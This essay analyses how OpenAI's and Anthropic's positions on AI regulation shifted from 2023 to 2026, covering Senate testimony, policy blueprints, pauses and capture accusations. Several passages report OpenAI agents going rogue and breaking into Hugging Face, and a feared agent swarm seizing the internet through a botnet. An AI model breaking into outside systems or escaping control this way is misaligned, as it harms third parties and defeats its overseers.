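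OpenAI had less reason to worry about regulation in 2023 than it did later, because of how it was structured. A nonprofit controlled the company, and binding commitments capped what investors and employees could earn. Altman presented both to the Senate as safeguards for OpenAI's mission.

### What had changed by 2025

By the next hearing, in May 2025, OpenAI was asking to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation to raise more capital. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, reported that nearly 20% of the company now worked in sales. About half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of AI had left by the previous summer. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced a global expansion of Stargate, its $500 billion data-center project. Goldman noted that Altman had mentioned safety dozens of times in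 2023 and hardly at all in 2025.

A company with those commitments loses more from each month of delay, so OpenAI's interest had shifted against prior approval. But the company had grown gradually, while its message changed soon after Trump took office. In March 2025, Axios (2025) interviewed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and reported that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to projecting confidence about the policies they needed to grow and beat China. The same week, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules*, 2025).

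The change may have begun earlier. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Biden was president, although it argued that such rules should be federal.

At the 2025 hearing, Altman told Senator Schatz that people want to use safe products, and that airline passengers don't think about "doing the safety testing" themselves, according to the quotations in Mowshowitz. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. Altman was probably making a point about consumers, and he wasn't proposing an aviation agency for AI. But the trust he described rests partly on prior approval, which he had called disastrous earlier the same day.

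### From a "New Deal" to a federal blueprint

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper with ideas ranging from public wealth funds to shorter working weeks. Altman compared it to the New Deal. Goldman (2026) collected mixed reactions in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that changes so large and politically difficult would not simply emerge. He called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". On this reading, a company can sound public-spirited by asking for things the government is very unlikely to do, while facing few rules itself.

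Leicht thought the industry could answer the charge of nihilism by spending its lobbying money to promote the ideas. OpenAI did become more specific within two months, and by September it was backing parts of a bill, which makes the charge hard to support. The charge fits its political spending better. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the biggest donor to a political fund that campaigned against the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a law OpenAI says it supports.

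Critics of the paper agreed with its main claim about government. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at the UN's technology office, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but said it was right that governments were behind. Soribel Feliz, who advised the Senate on AI in 2023 and 2024, also agreed, adding that nine Senate forums had already heard most of the paper's ideas and that the government lacked the machinery to carry them out. Neither has OpenAI's reasons for making the claim, so their agreement is better evidence for it than the paper is.

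On June 2, OpenAI made a more specific proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law. It would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI's job would be to recommend changes and "not to approve or block deployments". Developers would decide whether to release a model and would have to publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, developers could release the model without penalty.

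Altman was in Washington that week, asking lawmakers to fund testing at the Commerce Department and reject proposals for government approval. The blueprint would require companies to submit to testing, although The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* presents the visit as an effort to keep testing voluntary. OpenAI opposed only giving the government the power to stop a release based on the results.

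In its blueprint, OpenAI credits the federal government with "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", such as classified intelligence and knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons. This is a much warmer view of federal expertise than Altman's in May 2025, when he didn't think the country needed NIST to set standards. The government already had these capabilities then, so they don't explain the change, but new facts about the models might. Weapons expertise matters more once a model could plausibly help someone build a weapon, and companies had worked with CAISI on evaluations by the time of the blueprint. The two statements also don't flatly conflict, because setting technical standards is a different task from testing models against secret information.

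Under the blueprint's design, a company could also call the government capable without losing much if it turned out to be wrong. In the invented example from the first section, a three-month licensing delay cost the market leader $1.2 billion, and a badly run agency could take longer. If Congress set a 30-day deadline for CAISI, the delay would cost at most $400 million, however badly CAISI performed.

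Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded that the evaluation would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed. She also found that the plan depends on parts that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of human control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. OpenAI never defined "severe risk", a term that the provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all need. Khan worried that Congress might preempt state laws quickly and build the federal replacement slowly, leaving a gap with no working rules. OpenAI asked for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which puts the replacement first, but Congress could still preempt state laws before the framework was ready.

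Some of OpenAI's requests would burden OpenAI itself. It wanted CAISI to have permanent legal status, faster hiring, better pay and secure computers. A stronger CAISI would find more problems, which OpenAI would have to publish just as it was courting investors. OpenAI also said that liability rules should contain no "blanket safe harbors". Khan considered liability the provision that could give the other provisions consequences, but OpenAI covered it in one sentence and left the legal standard to Congress. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, on Mowshowitz's blog, points out that OpenAI also leaves unclear what should happen if the tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to release.

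Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further six days later. Their plan for the company, *Built for broad benefit* (2026), called for an international body able to slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. OpenAI was therefore willing to give a body that didn't exist a power it wouldn't give to CAISI. The company's interests explain this well, because an American veto would hold back American companies, while an international body could also hold back Chinese ones. But someone who sincerely believed that one country can't usefully slow down alone would want the same arrangement. OpenAI disclosed on the same day that it had filed confidentially to list its shares, according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI's "third phase" and IPO-day priorities*.

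### The Hugging Face breach and the training pause

In mid-July, Lehane was still mainly concerned with who should do the testing. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews" because federal experts with classified access could do them better. He is probably right about the classified access. The claim also suited OpenAI, which wanted one federal rulebook instead of fifty state ones. OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that Congress later adopts nationally. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* describes it more critically, as AI companies doing all they can "to work the refs".

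In one comment drawn from experience, Lehane said that the government was testing models before it had finished its framework, and that companies had learned they needed a "consistent and repeatable approach". He gave no details of what had gone wrong, but the comment at least concerned how officials had performed a task.

Later that month, two of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, went rogue and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that Altman, back in Washington on July 29, supported legislation to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had "changed tack" after the incident. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg and Politico, described more limited support. It reported that Altman was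 "certainly" in favor of cybersecurity guardrails and thought the government should be able to test models with new abilities, but didn't commit to mandatory vetting.

That reply was more guarded than OpenAI's blueprint, in which the company had called for mandatory evaluations eight weeks earlier. Altman may have taken "vetting" to mean approval.

The clearest case of OpenAI accepting a setback came in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Park noted in *Altman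 Calls for Pacing AI Development* (2026) that Altman had dismissed a 2023 public letter calling for a pause.

The pause is strong evidence of sincere worry only if a company that merely wanted to look responsible would have been unlikely to pause. After a public break-in, even such a company would have wanted to secure its systems, reassure customers and limit its legal exposure before a share listing. Suppose a company truly worried about the technology would have paused with probability 0.9, and one worried mainly about its image with probability 0.6. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now think sincere worry 60% likely. A long pause without a break-in would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI released Astra at the beginning of September, and everything known about how much it gave up by pausing comes from OpenAI.

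Even a very expensive pause would show only that OpenAI took the danger seriously, not what Altman thought of CAISI's testers or of Congress. If anything, a company that pauses voluntarily can argue that it doesn't need government intervention.

The pause also changed OpenAI's interest in regulation. A law requiring monitoring costs little for a company that already pays for it and raises expenses for rivals that don't. Lehane asked for such a requirement in September. A company that sincerely wanted to be careful and feared losing ground to careless competitors would have asked for it too.

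### The September reversal

On the first weekend of September, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called at the same time on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. On September 9, Lehane (2026) used *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to ask Congress to adopt mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Two days later, Euronews published *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026).

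OpenAI's September position reversed the one it took at the 2025 hearing, but most of the change came in June. The blueprint already included mandatory evaluations, yearly outside audits and incident reports, and Lehane referred readers to it for the details. In September, OpenAI still did not ask Congress to give any agency a veto.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests. In Lehane's text, however, the gate is an internal step at OpenAI, which had required Astra to pass an evaluation of its behavior before more OpenAI staff could use it.

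Lehane took three new positions in his post. He accepted that an imperfect bill might still deserve support. He wanted governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", though he didn't say who would enforce them. He also wanted companies to give prompt written notice when their models get past another organization's security and reach its protected systems. The rule would bind OpenAI, whose models had just done this to Hugging Face, but the proposal would have meant more before the break-in became public.

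Lehane said OpenAI was endorsing some of the California bills for the first time "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) also linked the call to OpenAI's rogue agents. Unlike Altman, who in 2025 said only that he had learned "how the world works", Lehane pointed to events that outsiders can date and examine.

OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the four California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, and AB 1864 would make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Only SB 1119 puts its main duties on companies that run chatbots, requiring age checks, audits and parental controls for chatbots that act as companions to children. The legislature had already passed all four bills when Lehane posted, and according to Stanciuc,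 Governor Newsom had signed two of them the day before.

SB 1119 is also the bill most relevant to the lawsuits OpenAI was facing over harm to users. Khan had criticized the June blueprint for defining safety as the prevention of catastrophes, which left out privacy, fraud and consumer harm. She thought the definition was defensible but convenient for AI developers. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 went somewhat beyond that definition, and it came when the company most needed to look protective of children.

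In the following week, Altman and Lehane made narrower commitments than the headlines suggested. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked Washington for an antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate a slowdown. Altman backed the idea of pacing, and in a post on September 14 he welcomed a federal framework but wrote that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption or a law to start. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI* that OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, a documented argument that a step is safe, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly.

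The next day, Lehane told a roundtable of lawmakers that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. CBS News reported that OpenAI supported "parts of" the bill and had never before backed a federal mandate for outside assessments (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). This was the first time OpenAI had backed such a mandate in a bill in Congress, but the blueprint had included audits since June.

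Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, where Altman testified in 2025. They also found that Congress was far from agreement, so OpenAI's September endorsements are weak evidence of what it would accept as law. Its conduct once a bill nears a final vote, particularly which clauses it tries to remove, will be better evidence.

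### The November proposal for limits on capability

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes" relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one that behaves as its makers intend, "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

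To apply such limits, someone would have to measure how capable each model is. The companies hold the models and would know the results first. A government could check those results only if it had access to the models and people who understood the tests. OpenAI had asked Congress to build that expertise at CAISI.

Altman told senators in 2023 that an agency should be able to withdraw a company's license. In 2026, he and Brockman asked rival companies to restrain one another. Their November proposal is stricter about capability, because it would restrict even a well-behaved model, whereas a 2023 license would have let a company build anything it could show to be safe. But it gives the government a smaller role, and it fits Trump's September accord with the companies, which relied on them to police themselves.

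How a capability ceiling affects OpenAI depends on its place in the race. A ceiling restricts the leading company most, because that company reaches it first, and helps the others catch up. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. If OpenAI held to that while a rival went ahead, it would be unusual evidence of sincerity, because the company would be giving up its position. Until a threshold is near, the statement requires no sacrifice and is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do.

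### Testing the explanations

Since May 2025, OpenAI has not supported letting any American agency block a release. It held this position in 2025, when Republican senators wanted few rules, and in September 2026, when it was calling for "extreme caution" and Anthropic had already proposed that the government be able to block models. The company's interests explain this consistency better than a wish to please audiences, because a veto is the part of licensing that could do the most damage to a company with expensive data centers and shares to sell. If Altman had mainly been telling audiences what they wanted to hear, he would probably have changed his position in 2026.

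Altman could have sincerely come to believe between 2023 and 2025 that an agency with a veto would misuse it, and outsiders could not tell this apart from a change that served OpenAI's interests. Some of his views do appear settled, since he wanted to spare small developers in 2023 and OpenAI still did in 2026. But he has never described a case of an agency misusing a veto, and his position changed as a veto was becoming more of a burden for OpenAI.

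OpenAI's general enthusiasm for regulation has varied more with the audience. Altman was keen on regulation before a Democratic Senate in 2023 and wary of it before a Republican one in 2025. Even within the 2025 hearing, he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that a "risk-based approach" made sense. In July 2026, Lehane credited Biden with creating CAISI and Trump with strengthening it, wording meant to avoid offending either party. The September call did not flatter the White House, though it may have been aimed at voters and at the Democrats who seemed likely to gain seats in November.

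Learning explains OpenAI's statements better in 2026 than in 2025, but it explains less than the company implied. The Hugging Face break-in in July can't explain why OpenAI returned to calling for mandatory testing, because the company had already done so on June 2. The break-in could explain the urgency in September and the new proposals on monitoring and notice. Commercial interest better explains the June request. California, New York and Illinois had produced frontier-safety laws, and OpenAI was days from filing to list its shares. A single federal law with no veto and a fixed deadline would have suited it well. The blueprint's requests on liability and the publication of test results suited it less, and they are the best evidence in the document that commercial interest was not the only motive.

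The lessons Lehane said OpenAI had learned were also mostly about models. Altman's only explanation that concerns government came in September, when he told Axios that he had expected Congress to act in 2023. He added that people struggle to "regulate the right things and not slow down innovation". Congress did not act, which is a good reason for a company that wants rules to turn to state legislatures and industry standards. But it doesn't explain why, in May 2025, Altman warned a Senate committee about going too far.

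The new Congress may help distinguish between the explanations. If a Democratic committee chair proposes in 2027 to let CAISI block a release, a company following its political audience should soften its position, while one following its interests should resist, at least until it sees whether the veto would hurt its rivals more. If the break-in changed minds at OpenAI about leaving the final decision to developers, Altman should be willing to discuss a veto even if investors dislike it.

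## Anthropic's statements on regulators, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI dropped the idea of a government veto after 2023 and had not returned to it by December 2026. Anthropic asked Congress in 2023 for tests that a model must pass before release, asked for less in 2024 and 2025, and returned to the stronger request in June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that over those three years the company had grown from a small follower into the AI company with the most revenue and the highest valuation. The table has the same layout as OpenAI's. A run rate is a year's revenue at the current pace.

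| Date and president | What Anthropic asked for | Who could stop a release | State capacity asserted or denied | Anthropic at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Biden | Tests that models must pass before release, with NIST in charge | The government, through its standards | Legal authority asserted; expertise still to be built | Follower; Google owns at least 10% |
| October 2024, Biden | "Targeted" rules: published safety policies and incentives to follow them | The company | Ability to write detailed rules in advance doubted | Run rate about $1 billion by January |
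| June 2025, Trump | A federal transparency rule; no ten-year ban on state AI laws | The company | Speed doubted | Run rate on its way from $1 billion to $7 billion |
| November 2025, Trump | "Responsible and thoughtful regulation" | Not stated | Nothing on government; companies' right to decide denied | Run rate $7 billion in October |
| January 2026, Trump | Transparency rules as the place to start | The company | Maturity of institutions doubted | Valued at $380 billion in February |
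| June 2026, Trump | Mandatory testing and audits, with power to block | The government | Speed, information and restraint doubted; more legal authority wanted | Valued at $965 billion in May |
| August 2026, Trump | Rules that slow frontier companies and spare smaller ones | No new request | Little asserted | Run rate $65 billion |
| September 12, 2026, Trump | Outside evaluators inside each company; agreed limits on pace | Unclear | Government help needed for coordination | Preparing to list its shares |
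| November 30, 2026, Trump | A federal law with testing, waiting periods and capability thresholds | The government or licensed testers, even for training inside the company | More legal authority wanted, for states too | Newly listed |

### The 2023 testimony

Two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Amodei (2023) told senators in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that new AI models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. He compared the models of the near future to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. The White House had just announced voluntary testing commitments by seven companies, but Amodei wanted Congress to require models to pass the tests before release. He warned that this could lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development" but said the slowdown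 might be necessary.

Amodei didn't claim that officials already knew how to run such a system. He said the science of testing AI was much less developed than the science of testing airplanes, and he asked Congress to fund research on it. He suggested NIST as the overseer because its job is measurement. NIST doesn't regulate companies, so Congress would also have had to give someone the power to enforce the results. In effect, he wanted the government to take legal authority first and build expertise as it went.

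Anthropic was small then. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked Amodei about a press report that Google had invested $300 million for at least 10% of the company, and Amodei said that sounded broadly right (Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*). That implies Anthropic was worth at most $3 billion. Mandatory testing hurts a company that trails the market leaders. Amodei also wrote of mandating the tests "for all models" and mentioned no exemption for small companies, which would then have included Anthropic.

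Amodei's testimony went only slightly against Anthropic's interest. No bill with the test he proposed was close to passing, and Anthropic was already marketing itself as the careful company. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the two professors who testified beside him, had no models to sell and asked for more regulation, including licenses. Their agreement is better evidence than Amodei's testimony that the idea was sensible.

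### Two years of asking for transparency

Amodei asked for lighter regulation once lawmakers were considering actual bills. He wrote two letters about California's SB 1047 in 2024 and later said he had mixed feelings about the bill. In October 2024, Anthropic published *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, which asked for companies to publish their safety policies and for incentives to follow them. *The Case for Targeted Regulation* also warned governments that they had about eighteen months to act.

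In June 2025 Amodei wrote an op-ed against a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Rogelberg (2026), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, quotes his warning that the technology could change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off." Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard. The ban, which the administration supported, would have benefited every developer, so he was arguing against his company's interest.

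The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In October 2025, as critics accused Anthropic of hostility to the administration and to startups, Amodei (2025) said in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that he still preferred one federal standard but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic had therefore backed SB 53, the California transparency law. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Its run rate had passed that threshold long before, so it was asking for a rule that would apply to it but not to most smaller companies. But the law required little change from Anthropic, which already published most of what it requires.

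Amodei's best-known remark from this period came on *60 Minutes* in November 2025, when he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He was not talking about officials, and a person can think that companies have no right to decide and also think that government would decide badly.

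Dario Amodei published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on January 26, 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a passage in which he doubted whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. His remedy was still mild. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that Anthropic thought transparency legislation was "the right place to start". He also called it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would keep developing it.

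### The June 2026 argument, step by step

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 10, 2026), Amodei explained why he had previously wanted transparency and now wanted more. It is his fullest account of what governments can and can't do.

1. AI improves much faster than legislatures act. Congress can take several years to pass a law, often for the good reason that governments have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. (Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello.)
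2. Regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Their rules can end up costing a lot and protecting nobody.
3. People struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This is the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge.
4. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI's dangers would take or how to test for them, so a law written then would probably have missed the worst of them.
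5. Transparency was the right rule for that period, because it would produce the evidence for a better law.
6. The dangers are now clear. Congress should require testing and audits, as it does for aircraft, and the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails.

Amodei had some inside evidence for the fourth step. He wrote that under Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had repeatedly seen rigid requirements set in advance turn out to matter little. Such requirements, he wrote, could take up 95% of the compliance effort while the rules left out bigger risks. The 95% figure seems to be an illustration, not a measurement. But the difficulty is real, because Congress can't rewrite a statute in a week, as a company can with its own policy.

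The first step is hard to reconcile with the fifth. If Congress takes years to pass a law and AI can become dangerous in months, a legislature that waits for clear evidence will always be late. Amodei partly concedes this when he worries that policymakers' early moves are at least a year behind. The slowness of Congress is a reason to pass a short law early, granting authority to an agency that can set the details of the tests and revise them. Amodei recommended something close to this in 2023.

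His claim that nobody knew what to test for is also weaker than it looks. He says the picture changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that turned out to be extremely good at finding security holes in software. But in 2023 he had told senators to give top priority to tests for misuse in biology, "cybersystems" and radiological materials, and a testing law built on that list would have covered hacking. He did get the order wrong. He had singled out biology as the danger to expect in two to three years, but in June 2026 he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber ones.

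The Hayekian point still holds once the dangers are clear. An official who knows that a model can break into a bank may still not know how much hacking ability is too much, or what the country loses if a useful model stays off the market for six months. Amodei would take much of this judgment away from officials. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published with the essay of the same title, would require each developer to hire at least one independent evaluator and publish the results. The government could then "block or deter" a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to worldwide revenue. Amodei told ABC News that he wanted officials to have this power "in a narrow way" (Leath 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*).

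The essay also gives two different explanations for the years when Anthropic advocated transparency measures. In the section on regulation, Amodei says Anthropic concluded that transparency was the right approach at that time, which is a judgment about what regulators could know. In the introduction, he says that such measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible", because most policymakers saw AI as just another consumer technology. That is a judgment about what politicians would accept. Both may be true. But if Anthropic asked for less mainly because of what politicians would accept, its requests in those years reflect its audience and are weak evidence of its opinion of regulators.

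Amodei trusts regulators still less outside his own industry. In the same essay, he holds up cars, airplanes and drugs as models for AI regulation, then complains that drug regulators typically take seven to eight years, partly because they assume that new drugs won't work. In medicine and other fields that AI will speed up, he worries more that regulators will obstruct progress than that they will miss a danger. He has a principled reason for this difference, since AI's risks are new and appear suddenly while those of medicines are familiar. Faster drug approval would also benefit Anthropic, which sells AI to drug makers.

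In its blueprint, published eight days earlier, OpenAI had praised the government's expertise but opposed giving it a veto. Amodei doubted the government's speed and knowledge and wrote that AI could not safely be left entirely to either governments or companies, but he wanted the government to have a veto. The two companies' policies were the opposite of what their opinions of government would suggest.

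His doubt about restraint had a concrete basis, since Anthropic had by then sued the Trump administration in a dispute over military use of its models. He proposed pairing the new regulatory power with limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which a company trying to please the White House would have left out.

### New evidence or a new position in the market

Anthropic learned something and became much richer between January and June 2026, so the change from transparency to blocking has at least two plausible causes.

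What Amodei learned is easier to check than what Altman learned in 2025, because Amodei named a model, Mythos, described what it had done, and published a good deal about it. Mythos had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei told Bloomberg that 271 of them were in Firefox. Software makers can confirm or deny such claims.

All of this concerns models, though, not officials. Amodei reported nothing between January and June to suggest that an agency had become better at judging AI. He argues for blocking on the grounds that the danger has grown large enough to justify using a clumsy regulator. That is a respectable argument, but it means his view of government competence hardly changed.

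Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company's run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. Anthropic can now afford tests that would have strained it earlier, and a veto no longer clearly works against it.

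Anthropic's 2023 request for a power to block is the main evidence against the suspicion that it asked for one in 2026 because it was in the lead. In 2023 it was worth a few billion dollars and was well behind OpenAI, yet Amodei wanted the same thing and made the same comparison to airplanes. Without that earlier request, the suspicion would be hard to dismiss. Interest can explain part of the gap between the two requests. Amodei was boldest in 2023, when the proposal was only an idea, and had mixed feelings in 2024, when California came close to enacting a bill. The political climate explains the gap at least as well, because Trump and a Republican Congress took over in January 2025 and the public had not yet turned against unregulated AI.

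His proposals became more favorable to small companies as Anthropic outgrew that category. A firm using regulation to shut out challengers would be expected to do the opposite.

### The capture charge and Anthropic's reply

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Co-host David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, repeated his accusation that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it can easily follow. Amodei, who seldom posts on X, replied there at length. Sacks then wrote that any new regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans wait in line to renew driver's licenses.

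Others had made similar charges. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company was scaring people with "dubious studies" so that open-source models would be regulated out of existence. After Amodei's September essay, Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship "and functions like a moat".

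| Charge | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|
| Rules will crush startups (Sacks) | Many of the rules it backs exempt companies below a revenue or spending line; startups are among its main customers |
| Rules will kill open models (Sacks, LeCun) | Amodei wants "rules of the road" that leave room for open-weight models but deal with their particular risks |
| An agency will create queues and hand China the lead (Sacks) | Exporting advanced chips to China is the greater danger; regulation can be good or bad depending on what it contains |
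| Warnings are marketing and turn the public against AI (Baker, Trent) | The public distrusts AI companies because they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised |

Anthropic's answer on startups is correct but incomplete. Its June framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The law would not affect a startup that builds an app on top of Claude, but such startups aren't Anthropic's rivals. It could hurt other model developers, particularly medium-sized ones.

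The position of the revenue line matters a great deal to the challengers just below the top. Suppose audits, testing and security cost every covered company $50 million a year, an invented figure. That would be 10% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million line and less than 0.1% for Anthropic, at its August run rate. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill, starts its heaviest duties at $5 billion in revenue, ten times as high. Anthropic had a safety reason for a low line, since a company doesn't need $5 billion in revenue to train a dangerous model. But critics who say the framework would weigh most on those challengers are right about the arithmetic, whatever Amodei intended.

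Amodei's reply on open models is the least developed. A developer can't recall a model it has published, so for open models a power to "reverse" a release is little more than a power to ban it beforehand. Amodei pointed out that open models also need a great deal of computing power to run and so don't solve the problem of concentration. That is true, but it leaves open what his rules would let an open-weight developer do.

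Sacks has a point that any queue does harm, and he could have cited Amodei's complaint about drug regulators in support. Sacks and Baker also have interests of their own, as technology investors. Kahn, the Fortune editor, thought the analogy with driver's licenses worked against Sacks, because most people favor licensing drivers. He also noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. But restaurants don't compete to release new models, so the comparison is more useful for judging whether regulated industries can stay competitive than for judging how much harm a month's delay does.

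Amodei contrasted Silicon Valley libertarians, who see regulatory capture in every rule, with people elsewhere, who see rules as a restraint on corporate power. He called both views too simple.

### Withholding Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in 2026 and had not released it widely as of June. In the *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* interview, Amodei said that holding it back had hurt the company commercially. If so, the decision is evidence that Anthropic cares about more than money. The strength of that evidence depends on how many companies that cared only about money would have done the same.

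Quite a few companies might have kept Mythos off the market out of self-interest. If criminals used a tool that finds security holes in every major browser to empty bank accounts, its maker would face a legal disaster. The model's reputation also brought Anthropic enormous publicity and the attention of governments. Customers reported running out of capacity, and a company short of computing power loses less by withholding an expensive model, because it can use the chips to serve other customers. Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little computing power. Anthropic's revenue was rising fast, and nobody outside the company knows how much faster it would have risen with Mythos on sale.

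Amodei's use of the episode is more telling than the decision itself. He argued that Mythos showed why government should be able to block models like it, when he could have cited the episode as proof that companies restrain themselves. Rivals could also have used his argument to portray Anthropic's product as a menace.

Anthropic also stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars when that was a significant share of revenue. This is good evidence that he means what he says about China, but not that he means what he says about American regulators, who didn't ask for the change.

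Anthropic's financial incentives do push in the other direction. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure". The same month, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Rogelberg).

### The two essays on pacing

On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reversed his January view that slowing down was untenable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also volunteered that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

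His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, democratic countries and their companies would agree on limits, and the United States would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Companies would need the government's help with the second step because some forms of coordination are legally risky.

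Amodei also wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That same year, he told the Senate that a slowdown might be necessary. The two statements are consistent if he meant that slowing was acceptable as a side effect of tests but pointless as a goal. However, readers of the September essay would not have guessed that he had ever accepted a slowdown.

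Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much government, while Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought the September plan contained too little. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to go public, and he wrote in his newsletter that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the listing. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish the bank. That is a fair criticism of the September plan taken alone, though in June Anthropic had asked for fines and a power to block.

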